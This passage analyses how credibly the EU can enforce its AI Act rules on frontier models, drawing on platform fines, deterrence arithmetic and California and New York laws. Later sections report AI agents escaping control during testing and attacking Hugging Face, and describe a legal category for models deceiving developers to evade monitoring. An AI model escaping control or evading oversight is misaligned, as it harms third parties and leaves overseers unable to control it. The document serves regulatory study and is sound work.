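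The Commission has spoken more boldly than it has acted. On 11 September its spokesman Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks it was the first time the Commission had raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. But mentioning a recall doesn't commit the Commission to ordering one, and a regulator that never intended to do so could say the same thing.

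Four months is not slow by the standards of the EU's platform laws. The Commission opened its first DMA cases 18 days after gatekeepers had to comply, but took about four months to open its first DSA case, against X. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by January, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X.

At the pace of earlier platform cases, a fine would still be more than a year away. The Apple and Meta cases took 13 months, Temu's took 19 and X's took almost 24. Counting from January 2027, an AI case would end in February 2028 if it took as long as Apple's and Meta's, in August 2028 if it took as long as Temu's, and around the end of 2028 if it took as long as X's.

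Almost any regulator would ask questions after hacking incidents in the news, so the requests should have changed developers' expectations only slightly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that developers start with a 30% estimate that the AI Office is resolute rather than weak. If a resolute regulator would ask questions 95% of the time and a weak one 85%, the requests raise that estimate only to about 32%.

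Developers would learn more if the Office opened proceedings. If a resolute regulator would open them by spring in 80% of such cases and a weak one in 40%, developers who saw proceedings by then would raise their estimate that the Office is resolute from 30% to 46%. If they saw none, they would lower it to 12.5%. These figures assume that the Office has a good legal case. If developers think the research exclusion protects OpenAI and Anthropic, they should learn less from inaction, because even a resolute regulator might decide not to bring a case it expected to lose.

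### A small staff that prefers to talk

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. The compliance team has 34 people and the AI safety team 38. About 30 companies received copyright questions. If each sends back a few hundred pages, the compliance team will have about one reply per person, besides its other work.

The think tank Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, called the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams together have 72. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the total would be 110, less than 70% of Pour Demain's figure.

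Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so it could be expected to ask for more staff. The Office also does not need to watch every company equally. Touzet of SaferAI, who counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, argued that the team should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A team of that size could probably follow a handful of developers closely, but it would have more trouble running several contested cases at once, each with its own experts, confidential files and appeal.

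Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. An engineer who reports that a safety test never took place could save the Office months of work, though outsiders don't know whether anyone has used these channels. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

Several organisations, including Pour Demain, pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. This may make the Office's staff numbers more important, since it can't count on developers to tell it everything it needs to know. According to Uuk, the organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance by checking evaluation results and how much computing power a company has used. They also want the Commission to follow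 its information requests with every later enforcement step if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

The Office's stated approach is gentler. In describing the new powers, the Commission said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the technical dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify.

This could be a good way to supervise a technology that officials are still learning about. Engineers may speak more openly in a technical meeting than in a letter edited by lawyers, and getting a safeguard added next month is more useful than imposing a fine in two years. But talks could drag on, as they did with Apple, especially if nobody has said when they will end and formal action will begin.

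Since August, the Office has at least acted as described. It left companies that were already talking to it out of some of its first requests. When the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic fell short, it sent both companies formal questions, even though it had been in talks with them. This is limited evidence that cooperation does not protect a developer indefinitely. But no fine has followed, and at the paper mills, formal notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

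### What the postponement of other rules teaches

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the model rules, EU legislators were delaying the same law's duties for many "high-risk" systems. These systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators moved them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

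Firms could reasonably conclude that it is better to wait before complying. European executives had asked for a two-year delay, and legislators granted 16 months for the first group of systems. Firms that had assumed the deadline would move were right. The amendment took effect in late July, only days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary.

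A small change in the expected chance of a delay can determine whether companies prepare early. Suppose a company can comply early for €10 million or at the last minute for €12 million, and pays nothing for now if legislators postpone the rule. Waiting is less expensive on average if the company puts the chance of postponement above about 17%. At 10%, waiting costs an average of €10.8 million, so the company prepares early. At 30%, the average falls to €8.4 million, so it waits. Once many companies wait, they also have a stronger argument for a delay, because they can truthfully say that the industry isn't ready.

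AI developers have reasons not to apply this lesson to themselves. Legislators could have changed the enforcement date for models while amending the AI Act, but they kept it, even though Mistral was among the companies that had asked for a pause. The proposal tied the delay for high-risk systems to the technical standards for showing compliance, which were not ready, whereas model developers already had the Code of Practice. Enforcing a duty that nobody yet knows how to meet can also damage a regulator's credibility, because the regulator will either punish companies unfairly or visibly excuse them.

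The same package also made the law stricter in one place, by adding the ban on AI "nudification" tools. Legislators seem to have eased rules they thought companies could not yet follow and tightened the law where there had been a scandal. The hacking incidents could also lead to stricter model rules.

Legislators may instead have delayed the duties for high-risk systems to spare local firms. Those duties fall on many European banks, employers and manufacturers, whereas the strictest model rules fall mainly on a few American companies. Such favouritism would damage the EU's reputation for even-handedness, but it would give OpenAI or Google little reason to expect leniency.

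The Omnibus probably gives frontier developers slightly more reason to expect that the model rules will stay in force, but also good reason to think that a future deadline could move if enough European companies objected. The next deadline is 2 August 2027, when developers must bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Few frontier developers will still depend on those models by then, so legislators could extend the deadline with little effect on safety, but companies would notice that a second date had moved.

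## What the platform cases show about firms' expectations

If AI cases take as long as the platform cases did, developers will see no fine under the AI Act before 2028. Until then they have to judge the Commission largely by its treatment of platforms. By early December 2026 the Commission had imposed seven fines under the DMA and the DSA, totalling almost €2.5 billion. Managers rarely publish their own estimate of the chance of punishment, so outsiders have to infer it from warnings to investors, share prices and what companies do before anyone investigates them.

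### Seven fines compared

The largest DSA fine went to AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace that had settled part of its case in June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the penalty on 20 July, for failings over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. According to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026), the fine was for breaching both the duty to assess risks and the duty to reduce them, whereas Temu's was for breaching only the first. Any leniency AliExpress earned by settling did not extend to the rest of its case.

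| Case | Months from opening to fine | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of legal maximum | Change in conduct | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | 13 | €500 million | 0.14% | 1.4% | New fees, revised again in 2026 | Pending |
| Meta, DMA | 13 | €200 million | 0.13% | 1.3% | New advertising choice in 2026 | Pending |
| X, DSA | 24 | €120 million | Unclear | Unclear | Plan accepted, work due January 2027 | Pending |
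| Temu, DSA | 19 | €200 million | 0.4% | 7% | Plan accepted, new assessment due early 2027 | Pending |
| AliExpress, DSA | 28 | €550 million | 0.4% | 7% | Plan due by 20 October 2026 | Planned |
| Google Search, DMA | 28 | €460 million | 0.13% | 1.3% | New layouts tested | Unclear |
| Google Play, DMA | 28 | €430 million | 0.12% | 1.2% | New terms for developers | Unclear |

Each percentage is based on the whole group's turnover in the last full financial year before the decision. Turnover was about $391 billion for Apple, $165 billion for Meta, $400 billion for Google's parent Alphabet and very roughly €125 billion for AliExpress's owner, Alibaba. Temu's figure comes from an estimate by The Next Web.

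X publishes no accounts, and its fine as a percentage of turnover depends on which companies are counted. If only X is counted and its turnover is €2.5 billion a year, the fine would be 4.8% of turnover, or four fifths of the maximum. If the Commission may also count Elon Musk's other companies, the percentage would be much smaller.

The four DMA fines each came to between 0.12% and 0.14% of the company's turnover, although the breaches differed and the decisions were up to 15 months apart. Applying the average rate for Apple and Meta to Google's two cases would have given a forecast of about €960 million in total, close to the actual €890 million. The Commission has not said that it uses such a rate, and with only four decisions the pattern could be a coincidence. But a gatekeeper that has noticed it can budget fairly accurately for a first fine, which would be about €130 million for a company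 with a turnover of €100 billion.

The companies seem to care more about the orders than the fines. When the Commission fined Meta €200 million, Meta said the decision amounted to "effectively imposing a multi-billion dollar tariff", according to Stocktwits' *EU Slaps Apple With $570 Million Fine, Meta With $228 Million*. That must mean the cost of changing its advertising. Apple complained that the EU's decisions "force us to give away our technology for free". Google responded similarly to the 2026 fines, telling Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*, that when it removed detailed travel results to comply, bookings fell significantly and the countries affected lost tourism revenue. All three companies have a motive to exaggerate these costs, but they chose to complain about them rather than the fines.

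Talks also continued after the fines, and the Commission has not announced a daily penalty in any of the seven cases. Even an apparent agreement may not end the talks. In January 2026, Meta told investors that it had "recently aligned with the European Commission" on the advertising choice it offers users. *Meta Faces Renewed EU Scrutiny Over Ad Consent Practices* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early March the Commission had written to Meta that its advertising model still broke the DMA.

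### Nationality, cooperation and political pressure

Temu and AliExpress, the two Chinese-owned marketplaces, paid about 7% of the legal maximum, roughly five times the share the American gatekeepers paid. But this is weak evidence that American companies are treated more gently, because X, the only American company fined under the DSA, may have paid a much larger share of its maximum than either marketplace did.

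American pressure may still have reduced the first DMA fines. Benzinga's *Apple And Meta Fined Nearly $800 Million* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from the month before the decisions that the EU was planning "minimal" fines to avoid escalating tensions with the United States. Pressure is a weaker explanation for the delay in Google's case, because the Commission took just as long to fine AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace that the United States was not threatening tariffs to protect. That fine came 28 months after the Commission opened proceedings in March 2024.

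Cooperation has had mixed results, even for the same company. Meta settled a DSA case about reporting tools in November 2026, but its earlier concessions under the DMA did not prevent a fine. Companies could reasonably conclude that an offer has to resolve the whole complaint, or that the Commission settles more readily when the change costs the company little.

Platforms usually appeal their fines. Apple, Meta, X and Temu have all gone to court, and AliExpress said it would (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). The General Court has not yet ruled on any of the fines, but it has ruled on which services the DMA covers. According to the European Commission, the court upheld its decisions on Apple's App Store and iOS, Meta's Messenger and Microsoft's Edge browser, and ruled against it on Facebook Marketplace. The Marketplace defeat had little effect because the Commission had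 already dropped that designation. So far, these rulings give companies little reason to expect judges to generally rein in the Commission, though none of them addressed whether a company had broken the rules.

### What companies tell investors

Listed companies in the United States must tell shareholders about serious legal risks, so their filings are among the few places where they put their expectations in writing. A week after its DMA fine, Meta warned that changes to its advertising model could make its services "materially worse" for European users, MyJoyOnline reported. A year later, in its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta still warned that the Commission might impose further changes while the appeal was pending, with "a significant impact to our European business and revenue".

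Meta, or at least its lawyers, therefore takes the order seriously. Lawyers tend to warn too much, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a real danger but have little reason to sue one that mentions an unlikely danger. It may be more informative when a company drops a warning. Meta's outlook in its first-quarter results named "headwinds in the EU and the U.S." (Meta, 2026). Three months later, the same passage no longer mentioned the EU and focused on lawsuits over harm to young people (Meta, 2026). Meta may have become less worried about the EU, or the American trials may have become more urgent.

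The first-quarter report also lists awards and fines against Meta that are larger than its €200 million DMA fine. In November 2025 a Spanish court ordered Meta to pay news publishers about €542 million for unfair competition, and in March 2026 a jury in New Mexico set a civil penalty of $375 million. Meta has also appealed against a 2024 Commission fine of about €798 million, about four times the DMA fine, imposed under ordinary competition law for its treatment of Facebook Marketplace. A company facing claims of this size may not treat €200 million as an important signal, even if it fully expects the Commission to fine it again.

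Alphabet's accounts show that the money a company sets aside is a poor guide to whether it expects a fine. In its report for the quarter to 30 June 2026, Alphabet said of the two DMA cases that "we cannot reasonably estimate a probable loss." The Commission imposed the fines on 23 July. Under the accounting rule described in Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the company records a loss only when the loss is both probable and possible to estimate. A company can therefore be sure that a fine is coming and still record nothing because it doesn't know the amount. Alphabet likewise recorded a charge for the €2.95 billion fine over advertising technology only in the quarter in which the Commission imposed it.

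It also covered that fine with bank guarantees instead of cash. A firm that appeals can therefore postpone payment for years at the cost of a guarantee, which further reduces the expected penalty.

In July 2026, according to the same report, a Stockholm court awarded the price-comparison service PriceRunner about $2.1 billion, before interest and costs, for similar conduct by Google, which had disadvantaged PriceRunner in its search results. The award is twice the two DMA fines combined. Alphabet has appealed, but if such awards survive, companies could come to fear a Commission finding mainly because it helps competitors sue for damages.

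Apple has said more about its grievances than about how likely it thinks a fine is. In April 2025 it said that the Commission "continues to move the goalposts", according to Michigan Public's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025). Taken at face value, this means that Apple expects enforcement but can't predict what would satisfy the Commission. That uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a company more careful. If Apple expects the Commission to object to anything it offers, it has less reason to start with a generous offer.

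### Share prices on the day of a fine

Share prices might reveal expectations that companies don't disclose. If a fine surprises investors, the price should fall. But on the morning of the first DMA fines, Apple's shares were up 3.4% and Meta's 5.6% in premarket trading, while the wider market was also rising. Alphabet's shares also rose on the day of its much larger advertising fine, according to TipRanks' *Alphabet Stock (GOOGL) Advances Despite Trump-Defying $3.4B EU Fine*.

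Alphabet's shares fell 7.13% on 23 July 2026, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.15%, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026). But the company had announced its results and AI spending the evening before, and Quartz (2026) reported that analysts attributed the early drop mainly to the spending.

The fine could hardly have caused the fall in Alphabet's share price. Alphabet has about 12.15 billion shares, so a fine of $1 billion costs about 8 cents per share. Each share lost more than $24 that day, about 300 times as much. Even if the fine had been a complete surprise, it should have lowered the price by less than 0.03%, too little to detect among a day's ordinary price movements.

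The effect would be even smaller if investors had expected the fine. If they had given it a 90% chance, nine tenths of the loss would already have been in the share price, and the announcement would have lowered it by less than one cent. A share price might therefore not move because everyone expected the fine or because the fine was too small to matter. Both were probably true in April 2025. The press had predicted small fines weeks earlier, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Meta Hit by Modest EU Tech Fines After Trump Threats* (2025) called the actual ones "relatively modest".

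Share prices would be a better test of the orders. If investors thought that fair search results would permanently cut Alphabet's profits by 1%, its shares should lose about 1%, or about $40 billion. That is forty times the fine and large enough to notice on a quiet day, but the search decision came on a very noisy one. An earlier fall is also hard to interpret. Alphabet lost 2.4% on a day in December 2025 when there were reports of a coming DMA fine, but Barchart's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* also cited a new EU investigation and disappointing sales at Oracle, which had set off a wider fall in technology shares.

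Economists reduce this noise with event studies, which estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market and average the unexplained part over many cases. *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) does this for EU cases against dominant companies between 1990 and 2014. The Commission's decisions had a substantial and statistically significant effect on the share prices of the companies it sanctioned, while court rulings did not. This suggests that investors took the Commission's decisions seriously and had largely made up their minds before the judges ruled. But these cases were brought under ordinary competition law. The DMA has so far produced only four fines, two of them on the same day against the same company, which is too few for averaging to remove much noise.

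### Did early DSA cases make platforms more careful?

The most direct claim about expectations is Christoph's view that early DSA proceedings made platforms more careful even without a fine. This could refer to the companies under investigation or to others watching. Fair evidence supports an effect on the companies under investigation. TikTok withdrew its rewards programme within four months of the Commission opening a case, and Meta has now agreed to simplify how people report illegal content. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will also remove manipulative messages, such as suggestions that users consult a lawyer first.

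Meta took a long time to agree, however. The Commission opened the case on 30 April 2024, set out its objections in October 2025 and made the commitments binding on 30 November 2026, with four months to carry them out. The deadline for a shorter menu will therefore fall almost three years after the case opened. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) considers the improvements superficial because they leave problems such as unjustified account suspensions unsolved. The case shows that Meta will make a cheap change to avoid a fine, but it doesn't suggest that opening proceedings alone made the company much more diligent.

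Temu is a good test of whether enforcement against one platform changes how others behave. It competes directly with AliExpress and has the same DSA duties. The Commission was already investigating AliExpress when Temu wrote its first risk assessment in 2024, so Temu knew that regulators were looking at marketplaces like its own. It still relied on general information about online retail. However, the Commission did not explain what was wrong with AliExpress's assessment until June 2025. If regulators don't explain what a company did wrong, investigating it may frighten other companies without helping them comply.

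Meta's risk reports also count against Christoph. Meta wrote the first before the European Commission had opened any DSA case, and the later ones after it had opened cases against X and then Meta. If those cases had made Meta more careful, its later reports should have dealt with scam advertisements better than the first. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta failed to learn from experience over its first four reports. That finding concerns only one risk, but X, the first platform the Commission investigated under the DSA, also left Grok out of all three of its reports.

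These examples have a serious weakness because they all come from companies that the Commission has accused of breaking the law. Suppose 20 platforms have poor risk assessments, and an early case persuades 12 of them to improve. The Commission then investigates the other eight. Anyone who studies only those eight will conclude that the early case had no effect, although it persuaded 60% of the platforms. The Commission doesn't open cases against companies that quietly comply, so the more successful early enforcement is, the more the remaining cases will consist of companies it failed to influence.

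The absence of a fine doesn't show that a company obeys the law, because the Commission chooses its targets, perhaps for strong evidence, public attention or political convenience. It has fined only three of the seven gatekeepers under the DMA. The other four may be complying, or the Commission may have chosen to investigate other companies instead.

Booking.com is one of the few visible examples of a platform changing its conduct without being fined. The Commission says that because of its talks with the company, hotels and other businesses can set their own prices and conditions, including lower prices on their own websites. Booking may have acted because it had seen what happened to Apple and Meta, or because it thought this rule was too clear to fight, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

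Researchers could test Christoph's claim properly with the DSA's public risk reports. The first platforms had to assess their risks in 2023, a few months before the Commission opened its first case. Reviewers could score each report, without knowing its date, for evidence about the platform's own service. Researchers could then compare the early and later reports of platforms that the Commission never investigated. If the later reports improved most on the subjects of the Commission's early cases, Christoph would probably be right. If they improved equally on every subject, the companies may have just got better at writing reports.

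### Two explanations for the same cases

The record may reflect firms taking enforcement seriously and expecting the Commission to insist on full compliance, or it may reflect firms expecting small fines and long talks. These expectations predict different behaviour at most stages of a case.

| Evidence | If firms expect strict enforcement | If firms expect small fines and long talks | What happened |
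|---|---|---|---|
| Before any formal case | They comply early and fully | They wait for objections | Booking.com changed after talks; Temu and X fell short |
| After a case against a competitor | They fix the same fault | They keep it | Temu repeated AliExpress's failing |
| After preliminary findings | They resolve the whole complaint | They offer partial changes | TikTok settled over its ad archive; Apple, Meta and Google offered too little |
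| After the order | They comply by the deadline | They make partial offers and negotiate | X and Temu submitted plans on time; Apple and Meta negotiated for months |
| Warnings to investors | They warn of costly orders | They treat the cases as minor | Meta warned of a significant loss of revenue |
| Share prices | Little movement, because investors expected the fine | Little movement, because the fine is small | No movement that can be traced to a fine |

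The second explanation better explains competitors' cases and the response to preliminary findings. The first better explains Meta's warnings, though lawyers' caution weakens that evidence. Firms' conduct before a case and after an order gives mixed evidence, and share prices fit both explanations equally well.

Under the DSA, X and Temu submitted their formal action plans on time. Under the DMA, Apple and Meta negotiated over changes that threatened their income. The DSA's procedure may work better, or the changes it required may have cost the companies less. Almost a year after it was fined, Meta (2026) still maintained in its DMA compliance report that its 2024 version went "far above and beyond" the law's requirements, although it had by then agreed to change that version again.

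A firm may comply slowly and partially because it doubts that the Commission will punish it, or because it is nearly certain of punishment but expects it to cost little. Suppose a gatekeeper puts the chance of a fine for a clear breach at 80% and expects the fine to be 0.13% of its turnover. Its expected penalty is about 0.1% of turnover, before any reduction for delay. If the breach earns it 0.5% of turnover over the same period, it will keep breaking the rule even if it becomes certain that the Commission will fine it.

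Apple and X both acted by their deadlines when the threat of daily penalties suddenly made the possible penalty much larger. This suggests that they were slow at other times more because waiting cost them little than because they believed the Commission was bluffing.

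## Whether these penalties would deter the release of an unsafe model

Even if the platform cases lead AI developers to expect the Commission to enforce the AI Act, the developers would still weigh the penalty against what they would gain by releasing a model before it is safe.

### An invented release decision

Consider a made-up developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Its new model has failed an internal safety test. Fixing the problem would take a month, and releasing the model now would bring in an extra €100 million in profit. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million. The managers think there is a 25% chance that the Commission will catch and fine them, and they expect to pay after two years. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected penalty in today's money is:

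0.25 × €600 million ÷ 1.1² ≈ €124 million

The maximum fine would be just enough to persuade this developer to wait. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would be about €12 million, and the developer would release the model. Even a tenth may be too high an estimate, since Temu and AliExpress paid about 7% of their legal maximum and the gatekeepers paid less than 2%.

The table starts from the smaller fine, €60 million, and changes one thing at a time, except in the fifth row.

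| Change | Expected penalty | Does the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|
| None | €12 million | No |
| The developer pays at once | €15 million | No |
| The chance of a fine doubles to 50% | €25 million | No |
| The fine is certain | €50 million | No |
| The fine is certain and the developer pays at once | €60 million | No |
| The fine rises to the maximum | €124 million | Yes |

The size of the fine matters most. Credibility can at best raise the chance of a fine from 25% to 100%, which multiplies the expected penalty by four, while the Commission could multiply it by ten by imposing the legal maximum. If this developer expects a small fine, it won't delay the release, even if it is certain the Commission will impose one.

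Credibility matters again when the fine is large. Facing the maximum fine, the developer delays release if it thinks the chance of being fined is above about 20%. A long appeal could remove this incentive to wait. If payment took eight years, the length of the litigation over Google's Android fine, the expected penalty would fall to €70 million.

The gain from releasing early is the least certain number. If a month's lead were worth €500 million, even a maximum fine that the company was sure to pay two years later would cost it slightly less than that. The Commission could not then deter the release with fines alone, because legislators set the cap.

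### Slow cases and hidden breaches

An order to the developer can't withdraw copies of a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. But if the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a safeguard or switch it off within hours. An order can then prevent further harm, though it can't reverse an attack that has already happened.

Enforcement cases also move more slowly than model development. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this. By July the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and in August it was preparing another, Astra. If a regulator had opened a case in February and taken as long as the Commission did with Apple,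 it would have finished in March 2027.

The delay weakens deterrence less than it seems to, because the company still pays the fine, whichever model it is selling by then, and in the invented example a two-year wait takes only about a sixth off the penalty. The delay does much more harm if the aim is to stop a particular model while it is still dangerous.

The 25% chance of a fine may also be too high, because an unsafe model can look much like a safe one from outside, and even the developer may miss a problem. California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company overlooked or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since told the state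 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the expected penalty from a maximum fine falls to €25 million.

Outside investigators may not supply the missing information. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI let two research groups examine the incident but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks earlier. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

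Regulators can learn of some breaches from employees and victims. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. But if a model escapes without damaging anyone's systems, there is no victim to report it.

Enforcement could even make breaches harder to find. OpenAI published its own account of the attack, and an investigation, a subpoena and a lawsuit followed. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than an incident the company reports promptly.

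### Racing against a competitor

The value of an early release depends on what competitors do. Suppose releasing the model a month early is worth €100 million to the hypothetical developer if its main competitor waits, but €300 million if the competitor releases its own model, because customers would otherwise switch. If the expected penalty is €124 million, the developer waits only if it is at least 88% sure that the competitor will wait too.

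The race between the two companies makes the developer much harder to deter with fines. But credible enforcement also eases the pressure to race, because if both companies expect the AI Office to act against either of them, each has less reason to fear that the other will release first. Some people in the industry might welcome this. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development.

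The reassurance works only if the rule covers every serious competitor. A company that doesn't sell its model in Europe could ignore the AI Office and still win customers elsewhere.

### Liability, customers and self-interest

A fine may be among the smaller losses a developer faces. Suppose the invented company is worth €300 billion, and its managers think an early release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would ruin the company. The expected loss to its owners is €300 million, more than twice the expected penalty at the maximum fine, so the company would wait even without the AI Act.

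But if the managers put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only €3 million. Self-interest therefore gives the least reason for caution to companies that underestimate the danger, which are also the most likely to release an unsafe model. A fine for skipping a required test doesn't depend on the managers' estimate of the danger.

The company also can't lose more than it has. If the disaster did €3 trillion of damage, its owners would lose €300 billion and other people would bear the remaining nine tenths. Insurance could cover some of that, but probably not a loss of this size.

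Liability works mainly after somebody has suffered harm. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubted that people could easily sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. But Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that in November four nonprofits sued five developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to freeze the development of frontier models. If that suit fails early, developers will have little to fear from private litigation until serious harm occurs.

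Customers can also punish a careless developer. A bank that pays for a model will want to know that it won't leak the bank's data, and may cancel the contract if it does. The bank has less reason to care whether the developer's test environment could endanger a third party, as happened to Hugging Face, so a developer's concern for its reputation with customers does less to protect everyone else.

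Some evidence suggests that developers restrain themselves. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). No regulator had yet fined a developer under the AI Act, but the pause came only weeks after a very public failure. KQED cited a warning by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that many of them were quietly weakening their safety commitments. Voluntary caution can disappear when it becomes expensive, so regulators need penalties mostly for the companies and periods where that happens.

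### Danger before release

The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a penalty for releasing an unsafe model would not have applied. According to California's complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to use more capable models internally than the ones they sell.

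A heavy penalty for unsafe releases could therefore encourage a developer to avoid the fine by keeping a model for its own research, where the model would still be dangerous and would have fewer safeguards than the public version would have had.

Holding a model back still means far fewer people can misuse it. It also costs the developer sales, so most companies will eventually want to release the model. But rules for releases can't replace rules for testing, and lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers testing.

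### Stopping the model instead of fining the developer

Giving the AI Office access to evaluate models raises the chance that an unsafe one is discovered. Developers don't need a licence from the Office to release a model, but if the Office's experts test it in the weeks around the release, they may find a dangerous ability before criminals do. The developer then has to expect discovery within weeks rather than years.

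The risk of a withdrawal adds a second expected loss to the fine. If losing the European market for the new model cost the hypothetical developer €80 million a month in profit, a six-month withdrawal would cost €480 million. A 25% chance of that is an expected loss of €120 million, almost as much as the expected penalty at the maximum fine. The loss from a withdrawal would also begin at once and be larger for a more important model, whereas the cap on fines depends only on the company's turnover.

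Withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop someone outside Europe from using it against a European hospital. If officials order a withdrawal because of a mistaken test result, they also take a useful product away from millions of people. That error is harder to correct than a wrongful fine, which can be repaid.

The platform cases offer little evidence on whether the Commission would use such powers. As far as the public record shows, it has never sought to suspend a whole platform under the DSA. In the nearest clear precedent, the Commission announced in April 2024 that it intended to suspend TikTok Lite's rewards programme while it investigated, and TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. The threat was believable and worked much faster than any fine, but it concerned a minor feature that few Europeans would miss.

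Withdrawing a leading AI model would be a much bigger step. European companies that had built products on it would protest, and the American government would probably do more than it did over Google's fine. But officials who had just seen a model break into a well-defended network would have a stronger reason to act than they had over a rewards programme.

Measures smaller than a recall may deter better, because developers can more easily believe the Commission would impose them. The Commission could limit a model to vetted customers for a month, or require the developer to switch off one function until testers have finished. A month's restriction would cancel the European part of what the developer gained by releasing a month early.

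### Enforcement in California and New York

Frontier developers also have to consider regulators in the United States, where California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

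New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reported that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the act's penalties and reporting rules.

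| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Action by early December 2026 | Requests for information | No known penalty | Not yet in force |

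Penalties of this size would not deter the hypothetical developer. It could commit 50 violations of SB 53, pay the maximum for each, and still keep roughly half of its €100 million gain. The state laws are more useful for getting information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while letting government bodies verify what the companies say.

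SB 53's first serious test went badly. At a hearing in August, a state official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena explain how an attack by hundreds of AI agents could fall outside SB 53's reporting rule. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack may have met some of these conditions, but it is hard to show that it met them all. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words, so their laws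 have the same gap. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, though a stricter law would also burden its competitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta is asking for civil penalties and an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models.

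The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state claims that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court appears to have ruled on any of these allegations.

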